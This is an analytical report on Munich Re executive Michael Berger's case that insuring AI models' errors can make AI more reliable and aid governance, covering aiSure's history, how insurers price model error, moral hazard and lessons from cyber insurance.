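# Michael Berger's argument that insurance can make AI more reliable and help govern it

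## What does Michael Berger argue, and does insurance help companies adopt AI?

Michael Berger is an insurance executive who has led Insure AI, the team at Munich Re that insures companies against losses from errors in AI models. Munich Re is one of the world's leading reinsurers, which are companies that insure other insurers. Berger argues that nobody can remove all error from an AI model, but that an insurer can measure the remaining error, price it and cover the losses. In his view, insurance rewards the makers of reliable models and gives their customers a reason to trust them. If he is right, a private market would push AI developers to make their models more reliable without a regulator having to act first.

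Berger made his case piecemeal, in interviews, podcasts and conference talks between about 2021 and 2025. His audiences were mostly business people, and he was selling the insurance he was discussing.

### Career and position

According to Siemens' podcast page *Insuring AI on the factory floor*, Berger holds a doctorate in finance and a master's in business administration from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley. He designed corporate insurance and reinsurance for Munich Re in Munich and London, and has worked in Palo Alto, California, since 2016. In the podcast, which Dewey published as a transcript under the same title, Berger traced the idea of insuring AI to an interest in how people should make decisions under uncertainty. Siemens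 gives no date for the episode, but the host's biographies mention four years of work on AI, beginning in 2017, which suggests it dates from about 2021.

Berger was Head of Insure AI when Emerj (2022) released another podcast with him in May 2022, and he still held that post when the trade magazine Risk & Insurance interviewed him in February 2024. By mid-2026, Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed Michael von Gablenz, also in Palo Alto, as Head of Insure AI. Berger's current post is unclear.

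### What Munich Re sells

An insurance policy moves a possible loss from one party to another for a premium. Before agreeing, the insurer underwrites the risk, which means it assesses how likely and how large the loss is and decides whether to cover it and on what terms. An insurer can cover many such risks because the losses seldom all occur in the same year, and it buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, in case they do. Munich Re mostly sells reinsurance, but it also owns insurers that sell to ordinary companies, and Insure AI began by selling through those insurers.

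Its product, aiSure, dates from the end of 2018, and the first policy covered a fraud-detection model. In 2019 the team insured a large language model for the first time, according to Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, a 2024 interview with Berger. Most business policies cover losses caused by an outside event, such as a fire or a cyberattack, or by somebody's negligence, but a model can cost its user money without either. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), Berger called this a gap in existing insurance and said that aiSure pays whatever the cause of the error. Depending on the contract, the policy pays for each error or only once the error rate crosses an agreed threshold.

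In its original form, the product insures a vendor's performance guarantee. The vendor promises a wary customer that its model will not exceed a stated error rate, and promises compensation if it does. For a premium, Munich Re takes over that liability, which may be larger than a young company can bear. Berger gives an example in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*. A client's model sorted harmful social media posts, such as offers of drugs or weapons, so that human moderators could handle the critical ones first. If the model did worse than promised, the platform would need more moderators or longer shifts, and the guarantee would cover the cost. The payment grew with the shortfall, and the guarantee applied only to uses that Munich Re and the vendor had specified beforehand.

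Munich Re has since widened its range of AI insurance. Vendors can still insure their guarantees, and companies that use AI in their own operations can insure their own losses from its errors. One of Munich Re's examples is a carmaker that uses a model for final quality control. Both groups can also buy liability cover against lawsuits, for instance over discrimination or generated images that resemble copyrighted ones.

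### The steps of the argument

Berger starts from the claim that every AI system is probabilistic. He told Risk & Insurance that however well its makers build a system, some probability of error remains that no technical measure can remove. Munich Re takes on this residual risk.

"Probabilistic" can mean two things here. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A fraud detector will typically give the same transaction the same score every time, and the uncertainty is in which transactions turn up. Berger's argument needs only the second kind of uncertainty, and his account of past claims supports this. In one case, a fraud model happened to receive more difficult examples than its training data had contained, and its performance dropped. In another, the relation between the data and the right answers changed. The client needed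 a couple of months to restore the model, and in the meantime its automated decisions were wrong more often than expected. Berger added that none of the losses came from a mistake by the data scientists.

Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, has described what may be the same kind of loss in more detail. *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025) reports his account of a card-fraud model that had learned to treat short-notice hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When ordinary customers began booking that way during the Covid lockdowns, the model's errors rose faster than the client could retrain it.

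A company needs insurance against AI errors only if the losses it can't prevent are larger or less predictable than it can comfortably bear. A model that keeps meeting new cases will almost certainly always make some errors, but a company can treat small ones as a running cost or have people check the outputs before they do harm. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the typical AI loss as frequent and small, and serious only when added together. A large bank would normally absorb such losses itself. A start-up that has given the same guarantee to all its customers may not be able to, which fits Bärnreuther's remark that vendors bring the team more business than corporate users do.

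Berger also argues that an insurer can measure the residual risk. Urosevic reports in *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* that Berger told the National Insurance Conference of Canada that insurers can price AI risk without waiting for years of claims. Developers already test their models on data held back from training. If the testing is statistically sound, Berger said, an insurer can use it to infer how the model's errors are distributed. He told Siemens that the task is to estimate the probability that a model will fall short of what its vendor has promised.

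In March 2024, Berger told Willard (2024), in *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*, that a company's model is not insurable if its testing procedures are too weak to support such an estimate. So the claim that AI errors can be priced applies only to models with good test data, in uses that resemble the tests, and the Covid case shows how quickly that resemblance can disappear.

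Berger said that aiSure serves to "incentivize the adoption of robust AI". He told Computer Weekly that the premium depends on the model's robustness, by which he means stable performance when the inputs vary a little, rather than a high average score. He complained to Siemens that developers often try several models and keep "whatever works on average", which produces fragile designs.

Berger says little about how insurance does this. He most likely means that the vendor of a robust model pays less for cover, or can get cover where a rival cannot, and so can offer customers a guarantee the rival can't match. This works only if customers care about the guarantee and the difference in premium is large enough to matter to vendors, and Berger gives no figures for that difference. His remark to Siemens is also about which models customers adopt. He does not claim there that developers build better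 models because an insurer is watching.

Berger told Dewey that users find it easier to adopt an AI if they will be compensated when it fails, and that the added trust helps the vendor win clients and grow faster. Insurance reduces the customer's loss when the model errs, and it also acts as an endorsement, because a large insurer has examined the model and staked money on it. Bärnreuther emphasised the endorsement when he compared Munich Re's role to that of TÜV Süd, the German inspection company, except that Munich Re also pays if its verdict proves wrong. That promise to pay makes the endorsement more credible, since a guarantee costs more to give on a bad product than on a good one.

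The terms of one policy suggest that an insurer's endorsement sometimes encourages adoption more than the promised compensation does. TWAICE, a German company whose software estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries, guarantees its estimates with Munich Re's backing. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, Bärnreuther explained, the customer receives eight times the fee paid for that battery. The payout doesn't depend on how much the customer actually lost.

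### Does cover lead companies to adopt AI?

Berger gave Siemens the example of Augury, a company that uses sensors and machine learning to diagnose faults in industrial machines before they break down. The sensors record vibration and temperature. In June 2020 Augury announced Guaranteed Diagnostics, a warranty that pays for repair or replacement if a machine fails and the software missed the fault. Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB), an insurer owned by Munich Re, backs the warranty. It took effect in July 2020, for new installations only and for some types of equipment. In December 2023 the two companies extended it to cover lost production, according to ABI Research's *Guaranteed Diagnostics*.

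This example illustrates the product well. The promise is simple, the loss is easy to verify, and a factory manager can see what the guarantee is worth. It is weaker evidence about adoption. Augury had been selling machine diagnostics for years before the warranty existed. HSB had also invested in the company in 2015, according to Claims Journal's *HSB Invests in Augury’s Internet Machine Diagnostics Platform Technology* (2015), so the group that vouched for the software already had a financial stake in its success. Augury now gives new customers the guarantee for a year at no extra cost, as advertised in its *What if your solution did more than predict failure*. That suggests Augury thinks the guarantee helps close sales, but it doesn't show whether customers would pay for the guarantee or would have bought without it.

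The sales history of aiSure is also inconclusive. Banham (2022) wrote in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* that the policy "found few takers" after its launch in 2018. Business picked up as more companies went digital and machine learning became mainstream, and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021. In Banham's account, the spread of AI brought customers to the insurance, whereas the last step of Berger's argument requires insurance to lead companies to adopt AI. Berger called the field a strong growth area in 2024, but Bärnreuther said in October 2025 that the team was still looking at each case individually and was "not yet in a really production mode". The most cases came from IT security, followed by renewable energy.

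The business has continued to grow since. The Bermudian insurer Mosaic now offers up to €15 million of AI performance cover with Munich Re, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*, and a partner, iTOO, sells aiSure in South Africa. Munich Re's product page names ten client companies, in fields from loan decisions to earthquake warnings. It doesn't give the number of policies or the premium income, so the size of the business is hard to judge.

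Munich Re cites survey figures to show that companies are holding back on AI, but the figures are weak evidence. In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, von Gablenz said that 74% of the companies "we surveyed" already use AI, while about 60% of chief executives hesitate to invest further because of concerns about liability and return on investment. He gave no sample size, date or method. The aiSure page repeats the 60% figure without a source and lists uncertain return as the only reason.

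A policy that pays when a model errs does not compensate a company whose accurate model fails to save money, even though Munich Re advertises its guarantees to vendors as a way of "guaranteeing ROI".

Another unsourced figure, alongside the 60%, is that 98% of chief executives see immediate benefits in adopting AI. It matches a result published in September 2023 by the software company Workday (2023), which may well be the source. People Matters reported that Workday's survey covered 2,355 senior executives in May and June 2023, with 895 in North America, 860 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 600 in Asia-Pacific and Japan. About 43% of the business leaders worried about the trustworthiness of AI, which a guarantee might ease. Only 4% of respondents called their company's data fully accessible, a problem that insurance can't fix.

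Better survey evidence comes from Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. It draws on answers from 600 people who help to decide on corporate insurance in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds said that they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers didn't commit anyone to buying, and people who buy insurance for a living may be more likely than their colleagues to see a need for it. Roughly a third of firms cited a shortage of talent as an obstacle to using generative AI, and a similar share cited poor data. The firms keenest on insurance tended to be those that already used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure with it, so they had adopted it before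 they looked for cover.

In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, 57% of businesses named errors, misinformation and hallucinations as a threat from adopting AI, more than named any other threat, according to Carrier Management (2026). Yet Gallagher also found that most companies had put at least some AI to use, and that skills gaps and recruitment were holding back over half of them. Dedicated AI insurance was still a niche product at the time, so a lack of cover cannot have been a general barrier to adoption. If insurance makes a difference, it is more likely to be where a single error is expensive or the vendor is too new to have a reputation, and most of Berger's own examples are of these kinds.

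The evidence for those cases consists of testimonials. Munich Re claims that a guarantee can "significantly shorten sales cycles" because the customer no longer needs a long trial. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that after Munich Re backed their guarantees, sales rose at TWAICE and at a company that detects faults in solar panels, but he gave no figures. He was more careful than the marketing when asked whether cover helps companies move from pilot projects to full use. He answered that this "would be the idea", and he described higher sales for clients as "always our hope".

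Even a documented rise in sales would be hard to attribute to insurance. Munich Re turns away models without sound testing, so the vendors it insures are probably better than average and might have grown anyway. A fair test would compare similar products sold with and without a guarantee. Augury could have run something close to this test in 2020, when its warranty covered only some types of machine, but its announcement of the warranty contains no sales data. Nothing in the public record so far shows that insurance caused a company to adopt an AI system it would otherwise have turned down.

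## How does an insurer put a price on an AI model's errors?

Berger proposes that insurers use test results to price an AI model's errors. To do this, an insurer has to estimate how likely a shortfall is and how much it would cost. The developer has to supply most of the evidence.

### From application to payout

Suppose a young company sells banks a model that flags fraudulent card payments, and wants to guarantee the model's performance. As Bärnreuther explained to Deighan and Diesinger, the company first fills in a form with the model's purpose, its type and how the company measures its performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the company's data scientists.

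The two sides first define the task and the inputs the guarantee covers, such as card payments of the kinds the model has already handled. They also choose how to measure errors. A fraud model can miss a fraud or block an honest customer, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the guarantee covered only missed frauds, a vendor could meet it by blocking almost every payment. Bärnreuther's solar-panel client avoided this problem by promising both to detect every fault and to raise no false alarms.

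Next, Munich Re inspects how the developer built the model. Berger told Emerj that his team looks at where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how the developer trains, tests, monitors and retrains the model. The team also wants the labelling to stay consistent throughout the model's life. If the labellers change their idea of what counts as fraud, the measured error rate will change even though the model is the same. The developer has to document all this and supply performance data. Munich Re examines those data under stress tests, over time and across subsets, as its underwriter Prosiegel explained in *Insuring AI* (2023). Bärnreuther added that the team judges how fast the developer could retrain the model if the world changed.

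Berger told Computer Weekly that the method works for any "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can readily explain. This is plausible because the insurer needs to know how often the model is wrong, but often not why. The insurer also needs the developer's cooperation, which Berger called a fundamental requirement.

To set a price, the insurer needs a distribution showing how likely each possible error rate is over the life of the policy, not just a single error rate. In the Siemens podcast transcribed by Dewey, Berger pointed to conformal inference, a family of statistical methods. In a simple version, the developer runs the model on data held back from training and finds the margin that 95% of its errors stay within. The developer then puts that margin around each new prediction, and about 95% of the resulting ranges should contain the true value. The method works for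 a distribution of any shape, but it assumes that new cases resemble the held-back ones.

Munich Re has published research on methods of this kind, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* mention techniques for pricing a model's risk automatically in real time. But Bärnreuther's account of looking at each case individually suggests that people still do much of the pricing.

The vendor and the insurer then agree on a threshold and a premium. Prosiegel compared the arrangement to reinsurance, in which the reinsurer covers losses above what the original insurer expected. Munich Re likewise covers only the errors above what the vendor expected. According to Bärnreuther, the policies last one year, so Munich Re can reconsider its price before the model or its surroundings change too much.

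During that year the developer records the model's predictions and compares them with what happened. This comparison can be slow or incomplete. For example, a bank may hear of a missed fraud only when a customer complains, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. The contract therefore has to specify which records count as the truth.

If the error rate crosses the threshold, the payout rises with the size of the shortfall. Berger told Emerj that this helps with the risk that a client will exaggerate a failure. He didn't explain how, but it's probably because a few disputed transactions could decide whether the client receives all of a fixed payout or none of it, while they would only slightly change a payout that rises gradually.

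Other payouts are tied more directly to the loss. Barker, a company that values luxury goods used as collateral for loans, pays the difference when a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. The policies that Mosaic sells with Munich Re pay automatically when a failure is measured, according to The Royal Gazette.

It can be hard to tell which losses the model caused. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* summarises a Financial Times report about US mortgage lenders exploring cover for errors in AI credit screening. The cover is for "excess" defaults caused by the model's mistakes, not those caused by a general economic downturn. In a recession, the lender and insurer could easily disagree about which defaults the model caused.

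### What moves the premium

In Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024*, an interview released in January 2025, Berger named three factors that affect the premium. A wider tolerance band lowers it, because the model is less likely to fall outside the band. Greater reliability, which here means robustness, also lowers it. The premium rises with severity, meaning how much the company stands to lose when the model leaves the band.

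He also argued that premiums show what a model's risk costs. A company can include that cost when it calculates the return on an AI project. If two models are about equally useful, the company has a reason to choose the one that is cheaper to insure.

According to Berger, companies have asked Munich Re which techniques they should use to make a model insurable. Such advice can influence engineering more directly than a price difference can. But he didn't name the companies or say whether any of them changed how they worked.

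### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not Munich Re's method. A model faces 1,000,000 fraudulent transactions a year and misses 0.8% of them on average. The insurer pays $500 for each miss above a threshold of 1%. If the yearly miss rate follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

Expected payout = N × c × σ × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))], where d = (T − μ) / σ

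N is the number of fraudulent transactions, c is the payment per miss, μ is the average miss rate, T is the threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of the miss rate from year to year. d is the distance from the average to the threshold, in standard deviations. φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(d) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

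With a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, d is 2 and the expression in brackets is about 0.0085. Multiplying this by 0.001, $500 and one million gives about $4,200.

| Standard deviation | Threshold | Chance of a payout in a year | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.0% | 2.3% | about $4,200 |
| 0.2 points | 1.0% | 15.9% | about $83,300 |
| 0.2 points | 1.2% | 2.3% | about $8,500 |

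The models in the first two rows have the same average accuracy, but the less stable one costs the insurer about twenty times as much. This supports Berger's view that robustness matters to an insurer even when average accuracy is the same. Raising the second model's threshold to 1.2% removes about 90% of the expected payout, because the customer now bears up to 2,000 more misses, worth $1 million, before the insurer starts to pay.

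This result depends on the threshold. If the policy paid for every miss, the expected payout would be $4 million for both models, since each misses 8,000 frauds in an average year. Munich Re also sells cover that pays from the first error, and the expected payout under that kind of policy depends only on average accuracy.

A premium covers the expected payout plus the insurer's expenses, its profit and the capital it holds against bad years. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of AI adoption, adds separate charges for expenses and for extreme losses. Its policies also have a deductible and a maximum payout, which the example lacks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) bases its charge for extreme losses on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In the example, the insurer's average loss in the worst 5% of years would be about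 $85,000 for the stable model and about $1.06 million for the unstable one. The example assumes that the vendor is as careful once insured as it was before, and that one client's losses are unrelated to another's.

A more serious problem is that the insurer doesn't know the true average or distribution. If the stable model really missed 0.9% of frauds instead of 0.8%, the expected payout would be about $41,700, ten times as high. A test on 10,000 fraudulent transactions could easily be off by 0.1 percentage points, because its standard error would be about 0.09 percentage points.

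Rare disasters matter even more. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something like the Covid lockdowns pushes the miss rate up to 3%. That alone would add $100,000 to the expected payout, yet the stable model's bell curve treats such a year as practically impossible. According to Urosevic's report, Berger told the Canadian conference that neither the law of large numbers nor central limit theory holds for risks like AI errors. Those are the usual reasons to expect averages to settle down and follow a bell curve.

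Berger's claim that test data can stand in for claims history faces a further difficulty. If misses were independent of one another, the miss rate over a million transactions would vary by only about 0.009 percentage points from year to year. Nearly all the variation in the example must therefore come from changes in the frauds or in customers' behaviour. Even a well-run test on last year's data is a poor guide to those changes. Results from several years would help more, but a start-up seldom has them.

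The example also suggests that the price signal may be weak. Suppose a bank insures its own losses and the insurer charges three times the expected payout. The unstable model would then cost about $237,000 a year more to insure, and the bank would get back about $79,000 of that in higher payouts on average. The remaining $158,000 equals the loss from 316 missed frauds, or about 0.03 points on the average miss rate. An unstable model could easily make up for that by being slightly more accurate on average. The signal would be stronger if the insurer charged much more to cover the risk of bad years, or if it refused to cover the unstable model at all.

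### What generative AI changes

Berger told Risk & Insurance that a hallucination, a false or misleading statement by a generative model, is conceptually just another error. Hallucinations are harder to measure than mistakes in fraud detection, where a payment either was fraudulent or wasn't, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is misleading.

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* (about 2023) deals with this by narrowing what the insurer covers. The developer must limit the evaluation to a single task and restrict the topics and format of the queries. The developer and insurer must precisely define what counts as a false or harmful answer. The tests should cover the whole range of permitted queries, or at least a representative sample. Where the data are too sensitive for that, continuous testing with human feedback can replace a complete test. The insurer can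 then count errors and compare them with a threshold, as it would for a fraud-detection model.

This probably works for a chatbot that answers questions about an airline's refund rules, but it would not work for a general assistant, because nobody could list in advance what its users might ask.

For discrimination, Berger's team turns a measure of fairness into an error rate. For example, it might compare the shares of men and women that a hiring model rejects and treat a gap above an agreed size as an error. Munich Re's paper acknowledges that a model that satisfies one fairness measure may have to fail another, and that a court may find discrimination even if the model met the agreed measure.

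A biased hiring model can also lead to a single class action on behalf of everyone it turned down, whereas missed frauds are mostly separate losses. The insurer can infer little about the size of such a claim from the model's error rate. Copyright cover has a similar problem. Munich Re can test how often a model's images are too similar to protected ones, but a judge may set a different threshold for similarity.

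Many generative products also run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that belongs to another company. The provider can update it without telling the companies that build on it. According to Munich Re's paper, the insurer can adjust the threshold, change the price, or pause the policy when it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model. Pausing the policy protects the insurer but leaves the customer without cover just when the model is getting worse. It is also hard to reconcile with Berger's statement that aiSure pays whatever the cause of the error.

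### GPT-4 and the preference for small models

Berger prefers small models built for one task. In Emerj's *Global AI Regulations and Their Impact on Industry Leaders*, he argued that they are easier to test and their performance is less likely to change suddenly. A very large model, he said, may have a low error rate in one use and a very high one in another. His example was a 2023 update to OpenAI's GPT-4, after which the error rate on certain tasks rose from under 5% to over 90%.

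He was almost certainly referring to a result in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. It repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime and found that neither version was really doing the calculation. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so both would have been right about half the time on an even mixture of prime and non-prime numbers. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether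 GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

Berger's figures are therefore correct for that test, but they are an example of bad testing rather than evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability. An insurer that relied on the March result would have based its premium on an error rate of 2.4%, when the rate on a fair sample was close to 50%.

Sudden changes in behaviour can still be expensive. In the same study, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but a product that passed the code straight to another program would have stopped working. OpenAI kept older versions available for only a few months, so its customers couldn't avoid the change for long. The study tested models from 2023, so its results don't show the error rates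 of current ones.

The case for small models is therefore only partly convincing. A company that runs its own model can decide when to change it, and a narrow task makes testing easier. But a developer can also restrict a large model to one task, and if the provider keeps that version available, the insurer gets much the same advantages. A narrow task also doesn't protect a model from changes in the world, as Munich Re's client found when Covid disrupted its fraud model.

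### Pricing AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks on their own, such as editing databases or making payments. Berger was answering a question about agents when he spoke in Canada about pricing from test data.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues largely agree in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and the co-authors include people from insurers and AI companies. They argue that agents improve so fast that claims records will always be out of date. Their pricing formula multiplies an incident's cost by its probability and by the amount of use, then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry, the risk of many clients failing together and the insurer's profit.

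Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a failure by testing the agent under normal conditions, and how costly it could be by having testers deliberately try to make the agent misbehave. They also want discounts for good safeguards. Berger gives no figures for such discounts in AI insurance, but Trout and colleagues cite some from other kinds of insurance. Safety reports can change a nuclear operator's premium by up to about 40%, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Discounts of that size might well influence a developer. For now, the formula is only a sketch, and Trout and colleagues describe the risk from agents as "largely unpriced".

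Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should price each job rather than the model, because the same agent can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. The price would depend on the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did. On a simulated set of customers, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 per job to $569. A single price for everyone had overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and given financial firms a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

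Those results are less impressive than they look. Xu and colleagues had no completed insurance claims to work with, so they calculated the losses using their own rules, and their method sets prices using much the same information. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, their risk score was only moderately good at telling failures from successes. It scored 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

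Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument is more useful, and it supports Munich Re's insistence on narrow tasks. The more different things an agent can do, the more past cases an insurer needs before it can price the next one. A fixed role and limited permissions keep that number finite. They conclude that an insurer has no comparable record from which to price a general-purpose agent without such limits.

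## Does being insured make AI developers more careful?

Insurance could make an AI developer more careful, because the insurer inspects its work, or less careful, because the insurer pays for its errors. In the claims record that Berger gave Risk & Insurance in February 2024, the losses came from chance or from changes in the data that retraining caught too slowly, and none came from a data science team's mistake.

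Underwriting may explain this. Munich Re turns away developers with weak testing, so the ones it insures probably make few careless mistakes. In that case, the record is evidence that Munich Re picks careful developers, not that it makes them careful. It's also possible that the policies mostly cover errors that no amount of care would prevent. Such insurance can't make developers much more or less careful.

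Berger didn't say how many claims there had been, and a handful would fit both explanations. Munich Re also had little reason to look for mistakes, because aiSure pays whatever the cause of the error, without anyone having to establish whether the client was negligent.

The slow retraining is a borderline case. The client couldn't stop the data from changing, but a team can choose how often to check its model's predictions against actual outcomes and how quickly to retrain. This is the only part of the record where more care would probably have reduced the loss. An insurer that monitored the model during the policy, instead of only inspecting it beforehand, might have limited the loss.

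### Why cover can lower or raise care

When someone else bears a party's losses, that party has less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard. The fraud model in the earlier pricing example normally misses 0.8% of a million frauds a year. Suppose its vendor guarantees to pay $500 for each miss above 1%, and a change in the data then raises the miss rate to 3% until the vendor retrains the model.

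If retraining takes one month, the rate for the year stays just below the threshold and the vendor owes nothing. If it takes two months, the guarantee costs about $833,000, and if it takes three, $1.75 million. Munich Re pays the additional $917,000 or so for the third month if the vendor is insured. An uninsured vendor would have to pay it, and so would have a strong reason to retrain quickly.

The vendor would still have reasons to hurry, because its customers might leave and its insurer might charge more at renewal. An insurer can also protect itself during the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual methods. The insurer can leave part of each loss with the client, charge careful clients less, monitor clients, make safeguards a condition of cover, and refuse claims from clients who broke the terms. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for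 stricter laws.

Insurers have a good reason to make their clients safer, since they keep the money they would have paid out for any loss they prevent after selling a policy. But competition can weaken that reason, because once an insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival that spent nothing on this can offer the client a lower premium.

### Where Trout expects insurance to help

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. How much good the insurer can do depends on how badly the company's incentives were distorted beforehand. If the company already took the right amount of care, an insurer could only leave things as they were or make them worse.

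Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), develops standards, audits and risk models for AI insurance. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

He expects the least benefit from insuring small losses and what he calls product accidents, where the victim is the company's own customer. A customer who gets a bad product can complain, sue or buy from someone else, so the seller already has reasons to be careful. He expects the most benefit where a company could do catastrophic harm to outsiders. Those people can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, and the damages might exceed everything the company owns. Managers also tend to neglect disasters they have never seen.

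Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern, according to Trout's review. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. It seems to have done little or nothing to reduce frequent, minor pollution, and sometimes seems to have made companies more careless about it. Trout doesn't say how large these effects were.

Trout does not apply his framework to performance guarantees, but insurance seems to have little potential to make developers more careful there. The customer suffers when a guaranteed model underperforms, and Munich Re describes the typical loss as small and frequent. A company that relies on its own model has an even stronger reason to watch it. Sue Turner, a company director, gave the example of Zillow at a panel held by the trade association techUK and summarised in Buckley (2026), *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation*.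 Zillow's house-pricing algorithm worked in testing but lost the company $300 million in conditions outside its training data, and the company's shares lost $9 billion in value. An insurer might have noticed the danger sooner, but it could hardly have given Zillow much more reason to avoid it.

Guarantees are also small by the standards of commercial insurance. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. The €15 million that Mosaic offers with Munich Re is far below that.

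Part of Trout's analysis is more favourable to Berger. Buyers often can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, which can leave sellers with too little reason to invest in safety. Trout thinks insurers can clearly help here, because a warranty backed by an insurer is a believable signal of quality. Berger makes a similar argument about guarantees.

Munich Re's liability policies may have more potential than its guarantees to make developers more careful. When a hiring model discriminates, it harms applicants, who aren't the developer's customers, so the developer has less incentive to prevent the harm. That leaves more for an insurer to correct.

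### Trout's proposal for the largest developers

Trout thinks the case for insurance is strongest for the companies that build the most advanced AI. They are racing one another for market share. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits. A big enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible before it had compensated the victims.

He thinks ordinary insurance wouldn't correct this, because insurers would avoid or exclude the largest risks, so he proposes a narrow legal mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, but their policies would need coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. A developer couldn't satisfy the mandate by using a captive, which is an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else.

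Trout would like the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool. Either way, one specialised insurer would probably cover the whole group. It would keep most of the gains from its safety research instead of losing them to competitors. It also couldn't wait to learn about the risk from claims, since the first claim might be ruinous.

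The cover would be expensive. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects ordinary insurers would not offer cover much above $500 million, which is why he wants a mutual or a pool.

Berger's model is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint company, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what its inspectors find. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the government also regulated these plants, so the decline alone doesn't show how much of it the insurers caused.

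A mutual would also belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, and he would require a high financial rating so that the mutual couldn't easily underprice its risks. These safeguards would work better against one reckless member than against a membership that all preferred fewer inspections.

Trout himself sees another danger in having a single insurer for the whole industry. Where companies are liable only for negligence, courts tend to judge them by their industry's normal practice, so the insurer might prefer to keep that standard low. Trout would avoid this by making developers liable whether or not they were negligent.

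### What happened in cyber insurance

The main evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and computer attacks. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), law professor Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Wolff write that US officials once expected insurers to learn from claims which protections worked, and to give discounts to companies that used them. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did little to make computer systems safer.

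Insurers mostly asked clients to fill in long questionnaires about whether they encrypted their data, patched their software regularly, had a plan for responding to an attack, and used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A truthful yes could still be misleading, since a company might encrypt its data badly or leave a few old accounts without the second check. Because insurers had trouble judging a client's security, most set premiums by its revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security often got no discount for it.

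Insurers also had trouble finding out which safeguards worked. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 a wave of ransomware claims surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. Even insurers' own claims files were incomplete. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record in court.

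Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Companies seldom have to report AI failures, and outsiders may never learn that a model played a part in one. The systems change quickly, and experts agree on broad ideas such as audits and adversarial testing but not on which safeguards work best. Few insurers employ people who could assess a complex AI system. An insurer that hired them could lose business, because clients and brokers prefer a light inspection.

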